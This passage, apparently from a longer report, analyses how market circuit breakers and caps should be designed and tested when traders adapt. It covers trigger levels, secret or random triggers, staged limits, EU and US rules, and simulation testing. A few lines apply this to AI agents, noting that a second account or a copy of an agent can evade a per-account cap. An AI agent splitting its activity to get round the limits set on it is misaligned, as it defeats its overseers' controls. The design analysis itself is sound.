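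## Which designs hold up when the governed party adapts?

The designer of a safeguard has to choose its trigger, whether to publish that trigger, and what happens when someone reaches it. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from markets, but much of the reasoning also applies to limits on AI agents.

### Where to set the trigger

Tight triggers cut the fall in Mizuta and Yagi's simulated crash from about 2,050 points to about 300, but their agents, unlike investors, did not anticipate the safeguard. The borrowing model by Hui Chen and colleagues implies that data from before a rule is introduced understate how often it will halt trading.

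This mistake leads to more unexpected halts when the trigger is tight. Suppose an index fell at least 4% on 40 days in the past ten years, and the fall reached 5% on 10 of those days. A regulator who sets the trigger at 5% expects one halt a year. If fear of a halt doubles the chance that a 4% fall becomes a 5% fall, there will be two a year, or ten extra in a decade. Suppose the index also fell 9% on four days and reached 10% on one of them. With a trigger at 10%, the same doubling would add only one halt in ten years.

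Chen told Vereckey that a tight trigger would often set off the extra volatility and leave the market more fragile. He would give China a wider band than America's because Chinese shares swing more, but China's first trigger in 2016 was tighter than America's.

A loose trigger may fail to halt trading when a halt would help. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the American price band for single shares never paused trading after a fake headline, because it followed the price down. One remedy is to measure the price against two references. Guillaumie and colleagues explain that a static reference, such as the previous close, catches gradual moves over the day, while a dynamic one, such as the last trade, catches sudden jumps and typing errors.

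A rule for interrupting trading is harder to avoid if it measures price moves from both the last trade and the previous close. Suppose a share closed at €100, and its exchange interrupts trading if a trade would be 3% from the last one or 8% from the close. A seller who lowers the price by €1 with each trade never reaches the 3% limit, but the eighth trade, at €92, would reach the 8% limit.

Chen also doubts that a breaker should depend on price alone, and wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Lera and colleagues' model is consistent with this, since a trigger based on volatility weakened the magnet effect. But some signs of disorder are easy to fake. If a halt depended on how many orders were waiting, traders who wanted one could cancel their orders at almost no cost, whereas pushing an index down 7% takes a great deal of money.

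### Whether to reveal it

An exchange could hide its trigger or change it at random. For example, instead of using a fixed 5% trigger that everyone knows, it could draw one each morning, with every level between 4% and 8% equally likely. Traders would know the range but not the day's figure.

If the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere between a 4% and an 8% fall in the index, a fall from 4% to 5% has a 25% chance of causing a halt. If no halt comes, the trigger must lie in the remaining three points, so a further fall to 6% has a 33% chance of causing one. The chance rises to 50% between 6% and 7%, and to 100% between 7% and 8%.

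Whether this changes anyone's behaviour depends on how likely the index is to keep falling. The table gives the chance of a halt before the close, assuming that at every level the index has an even chance of falling another full point that day. If a trigger lies partway through a point, the halt is counted only when the index reaches the end of that point.

| Fall so far | Fixed at 5% | Fixed at 6% | Drawn between 4% and 8% |
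|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| 3% | 25% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 4% | 50% | 25% | 23.4% |
| 5% | Halted | 50% | 29.2% |
| 6% | Halted | Halted | 37.5% |
| 7% | Halted | Halted | 50% |

In the earlier example of fifty shareholders, an ordinary holder wants to sell once the chance of a halt passes about 16.7%. With a fixed 5% trigger she sells when the index is down 3%, and with the random one she waits until it is down 4%. But the random trigger averages 6%, and she would also wait until 4% with a fixed 6% trigger. She sells later because the trigger is looser, and the randomness doesn't delay her any further.

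Randomness does change the behaviour of holders with less to lose from a halt. A holder who can tolerate a 30% chance of a halt sells when the price is down 5% under the fixed 6% trigger, and when it is down 6% under the random one. A holder who can tolerate a 40% chance sells at 5% down under the fixed trigger and 7% down under the random one. Random triggers spread the selling over more of the fall, so fewer orders arrive at once, but everyone who wanted to sell early still does.

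The exchange could also give each further percentage point of decline past 4% the same 25% chance of triggering a halt, so that traders could never be certain one was coming. However, an index that fell 14% would have about a 6% chance of not having been halted.

Traders who often meet a hidden trigger can soon work out where it is if it stays the same. If one stock trades 4.8% below its reference price without interruption and a similar stock is interrupted at 5.2%, the trigger lies between the two. A firm that trades thousands of stocks can narrow the range quickly. If the trigger is redrawn at random each day, traders can learn only the range it is drawn from. Clapham found that trading slowed near both disclosed and undisclosed triggers, which gives little reason to expect much from secrecy, at least where interruptions are short.

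Keeping a trigger secret also has drawbacks. Large firms can estimate it from their own records and small investors can't, so secrecy favors those best able to exploit the trigger. Exchange staff who know the figure have an incentive to leak it. And a fund that must raise cash by the close can't judge whether it will be able to, so it may sell earlier than it would if the trigger were known.

Under draft rules in the *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) from ESMA, Europe's securities regulator, a trading venue must publish its policy on slowing down members' orders but may keep the maximum number of orders per second secret. A member can probably find its own limit by sending orders faster until the venue refuses one, so the secrecy would mostly prevent members from planning around the limit before they first reach it.

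### Rules or judgement

If officials decide each halt case by case, traders have no fixed level to plan around. In *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (1995), which followed his 1994 model, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave another reason to prefer discretion. Kim, Yagüe and Yang (2003), in *Trading Halts or Price Limits*, summarise his argument that officials can consider a share's liquidity and volatility, whereas a rule reacts only to the size of the price move. Telser had argued in 1981, without a formal model, that price limits are better because people can predict them.

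Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches in Spain, which used both. The securities regulator could suspend trading in a share for as long as it thought necessary, usually because of company news, and most shares had a daily price limit of 15% whatever the cause of the move. Trading increased after both suspensions and limit hits. Volatility stayed level after suspensions but rose after limit hits. The bid-ask spread narrowed after suspensions and widened after the price hit its lower limit.

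This favours judgement, but the suspended companies were larger and traded more than the other group. The reason for a suspension also usually became public while it lasted, so the news itself may have calmed trading. A laboratory study by Coursey and Dyl (1990) found the reverse order, with prices adjusting best when nothing interrupted trading, next best under price limits and worst under halts. However, its traders all had the same information, so a halt could not help spread it.

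Officials' judgement is also hard to check. American exchanges have discretion over some halts in single shares, and between 2012 and 2015 at least five halts occurred on 97% of trading days, with an average price move of 11%. *Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2018) describes how exchanges decide as still something of a mystery. Traders will try to guess these decisions, and those who know the officials' habits will guess better. Officials may also have a stake in the decision, since an exchange loses fees when it stops trading and a fund manager keeps money in the fund by stopping withdrawals. In 2023 the SEC rejected letting fund boards decide when to stop withdrawals, partly because investors would run at any sign of strain.

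People are also too slow to respond to some emergencies. The Flash Crash ended within minutes, and a program that sends hundreds of requests a second could do damage before anyone read the alert.

Between November 1999 and May 2001, Spain combined automatic price limits with human judgement. When a share hit its limit, the company that ran the market could suspend it, look at its liquidity, volatility and news, and decide whether to widen the limit. The limit acted at once, and judgement came in afterwards, when there was time for it. Similarly, ESMA's draft requires a venue's system to reject any order above a maximum size, but the venue must also have a procedure for allowing larger orders on request. A firm with a good reason to exceed the cap therefore has less need to split its order.

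### A sudden stop or a gradual slowdown

A safeguard can cut off activity all at once or restrict it in stages. Stages should reduce the rush to act before the safeguard takes effect, because people lose less at each one. In the example of the fifty shareholders, anyone trapped by a halt lost 3%, and the run became self-sustaining after seven sales.

Suppose instead that the market restricts selling in five stages, each of which costs every holder 0.6%. The chance of the first stage starts at 10% and rises by one point with every sale, as before, and each later stage is half as likely as the one before it. The average loss from holding is the chance of the first stage times 0.6% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 1.16%. Only after 34 people have sold does this loss exceed the 0.5% cost of selling.

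The improvement depends on the later stages being unlikely. If reaching the first stage made the others certain, holders would face the full 3% again and run after seven sales. Real markets have come close to this. In America in 1997 and in China in 2016, the second trigger was less than three points beyond the first, and the index reached it soon after every first halt. Today's American triggers are six and seven points apart. The first stage also works as a warning, so a designer who wants people to stay calm after it has to set the next trigger well beyond it.

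Rate limits and spending caps can either refuse everything above a set number or make each extra unit slower or more expensive. A hard limit encourages people to stay just under it. A gradual penalty has no such threshold, but it also doesn't cap the total, because some parties will accept the delay or pay the extra charge. Lamb and colleagues' budget experiments with language models showed a similar trade-off between fixed and gradual penalties.

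Which design holds up depends on what happens when the limit is exceeded. If an exchange's computers fail at 10,000 messages a second, a charge that deters most firms is not enough, and the exchange needs a hard stop below that rate. It can also start slowing messages at 7,000 a second, so that fewer firms reach the hard stop.

### What happens after the trigger

A longer closure gives traders more reason to trade before it starts, and evidence from 1997 and from Ackert and colleagues' first laboratory markets suggests that they do rush. Supporters of longer breaks reply that information takes time to spread. Kodres adds that trade-processing systems may need time to catch up, and that any sign of trouble in them would add mistrust to the panic.

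How traders use a pause seems to matter as well as its length. Kim and colleagues cite a study of Nasdaq halts which found that reopening after 90 minutes of published quotes reduced uncertainty more than reopening after only five. Another study they cite found that traders on the New York exchange revised their orders during halts, and that these revisions helped to predict the new price. A pause in which nobody can see any orders would be much less useful.

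During Europe's short trading interruptions, traders can enter and change orders while the auction builds up, so people have information to look at. Guillaumie and colleagues found that volatility was significantly lower after these interruptions, and that the interruptions did not harm how prices take in news. However, spreads widened, and the finding applies mainly to calmer periods.

The auction is also where randomness does the least harm. Its random ending makes it harder to distort the price by entering a large order at the last instant, and honest traders have little reason to care whether the auction lasts thirty seconds more or less. Uncertainty about whether the market will halt at all matters much more to a trader who needs cash.

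### One venue or all of them

Whether a halt should cover every venue depends on how large the other venues are. Small ones hardly matter, because trading there mostly stops anyway. If a venue can set its own price, leaving it open gives frightened holders a way out but also lets the selling continue. The 2020 US rules compromised by halting stock futures together with shares and reopening the futures first.

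The case for covering every venue is stronger for caps on positions or spending. A cap doesn't trap traders in their positions, so they don't need an uncovered venue as an exit, and leaving one open only lets their total grow, as Amaranth's did. For AI agents, a second account or a second copy of the agent is the equivalent of another exchange. A cap on each account limits very little unless the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

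### What European and American rules require

The EU leaves most of the design to each exchange. MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading after a significant price move, and their triggers must take into account the asset's liquidity and the kinds of users. After the 2022 energy crisis, legislators extended this requirement to emergencies. They also made national authorities responsible for stepping in when an exchange fails to act in a disorderly market.

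ESMA's draft standards spell out how exchanges should do this. American rules, by contrast, set the same figures for everyone.

| | ESMA's draft for EU venues | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each venue sets its own by a written method, which it reviews every year | 7%, 13% and 20% for the whole market; common bands for single shares |
| Reference price | Static and dynamic, unless the venue shows that one is enough | Previous close for the whole market; five-minute average for single shares |
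| What traders can find out | How the breaker works, its reference price and the shortest possible halt; the permitted range only where the venue rejects orders instead of halting | All triggers and the length of each halt |
| Other venues | Authorities decide whether they should stop too | All stock exchanges stop |

The European procedure for extending a trading halt to other venues is slow compared with most interruptions, which last about four minutes. When a venue that matters for a share's liquidity halts trading, it has to notify the authorities, who then consider a halt elsewhere. The procedure can therefore be useful only in a longer emergency.

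Exchanges must also consider how often their breakers took effect in previous years. This is better evidence than data from before the rule because it includes any rush to trade that the breaker causes. But an exchange can't tell from the count how many of the price moves that set off the breaker would have happened without it, so tightening the trigger in response to frequent interruptions could make them more frequent.

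The draft is not yet law. ESMA sent it to the European Commission on 10 April 2025, and the Commission had three months to decide. In October 2025, the Commission postponed 115 planned financial measures until 1 October 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non-essential level 2 acts* (2025). Some of these measures fall under MiFID II, which may explain the delay. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026) enacts another part of ESMA's package, which covers an unrelated cap on trading without published quotes. There is no sign that the Commission has adopted the part on circuit breakers.

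Until it does, the older rules apply. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) was still in force in September 2026. Under guidelines that ESMA (2017) issued the same year, venues should immediately announce a halt's start, its type, any extension and its end. The delay changes little in practice, because ESMA says its draft mostly turns existing guidance into binding law.

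### Testing against traders who adapt

ESMA's draft would require venues to test a circuit breaker before they introduce it. An obvious way to do this is to replay past trading with the new rule switched on. Replay shows whether the software stops trading at the right moment and how the system handles a surge in messages. It can't show how traders would adapt, because the people who sent the recorded orders weren't subject to the rule.

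In the example of the index that fell 4% on 40 days, a replay with a 5% trigger would produce exactly ten halts, even if traders' fear of the trigger would have doubled that number in the real market. A replay also cannot show what people would have done after a halt, because the orders in the file come from a market that never stopped.

To find out, the traders in the test have to be able to learn while the safeguard is running. The experiment with two groups of agents, one trained with a pause and one without, would show whether programs learn to sell early. Choosing between designs calls for more:

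- **Keep the agents learning while the rule changes.** The tester can move the trigger, hide it, draw it at random or open a second venue, and record how many halts the agents need before they respond.
- **Train one agent against the rest.** With the other agents' behaviour held fixed, one agent learns to earn as much as it can. If it finds a large profit near the trigger, other traders would have a reason to copy it.
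- **Give the agents something to lose.** They need debts, bills or a deadline.
- **Use invented rules for language models.** A 6.3% trigger on a fictional exchange prevents a model from simply recalling what happened in March 2020.
- **Repeat the training from many random starts and report the worst results.** An average can hide the one run in twenty that found the exploit.

Passing a test shows only that a design held up against the agents tested, given how much practice they had. A failure is more informative because it identifies a particular weakness that the designer can fix before testing again.

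The draft standards do not ask for anything like this. They would have trading firms certify that their programs don't contribute to disorder, and have venues provide simulated markets where the programs can be tested, as realistic as possible and including disorderly conditions. If a simulator contains the real triggers, a firm can train its program against them as often as it likes, which would remove the main obstacle to learning about rare halts. The exchange could also get an early warning by watching what the programs learn to do in the simulator.

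### Signs to look for after launch

Some responses will appear only in the real market. For a cap on positions, messages or spending, the clearest sign of adaptation is bunching just under the limit, especially if the bunching moves when the limit does. If several accounts trade alike and each stops just short of the cap, that suggests one owner has split the activity among them.

When traders adapt to a price trigger, there can be a gap in the daily lows just short of it. Suppose trading stops at a 7% fall, and a smooth curve fitted to smaller and larger falls predicts that twelve days should have their lowest price between 6% and 7% down. If only five do, and seven more days than expected reach 7%, the trigger is probably pulling prices toward it. If twenty days have their lowest price in that range and fewer than expected reach 7%, traders are probably holding back. Either pattern shows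 up only with many cases, so this method works for interruptions in single shares but not for market-wide halts.

Faster price moves near a trigger are weaker evidence of adaptation unless they are compared with moves near the same level when it was not a trigger, as in Du and colleagues' Korean study. An exchange can make this comparison possible by introducing a new trigger for a random half of its shares first and the rest later. It should also watch order books, because in China the hurried orders appeared as sudden jumps while the average speed hardly changed. If early selling starts further from the trigger as the months pass, traders are probably still learning.

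Outside researchers may have trouble checking whether traders in Europe have adapted to circuit breakers, because only the exchanges and the authorities would have the necessary records. ESMA first proposed that venues publish, at least once a year, how often their circuit breakers took effect. Several respondents objected that detailed figures could mislead the public or help manipulators. One warned that exchanges might loosen their triggers to keep the published count low, an example of Goodhart's law. ESMA dropped the requirement, and venues would instead describe these events to their national authority.
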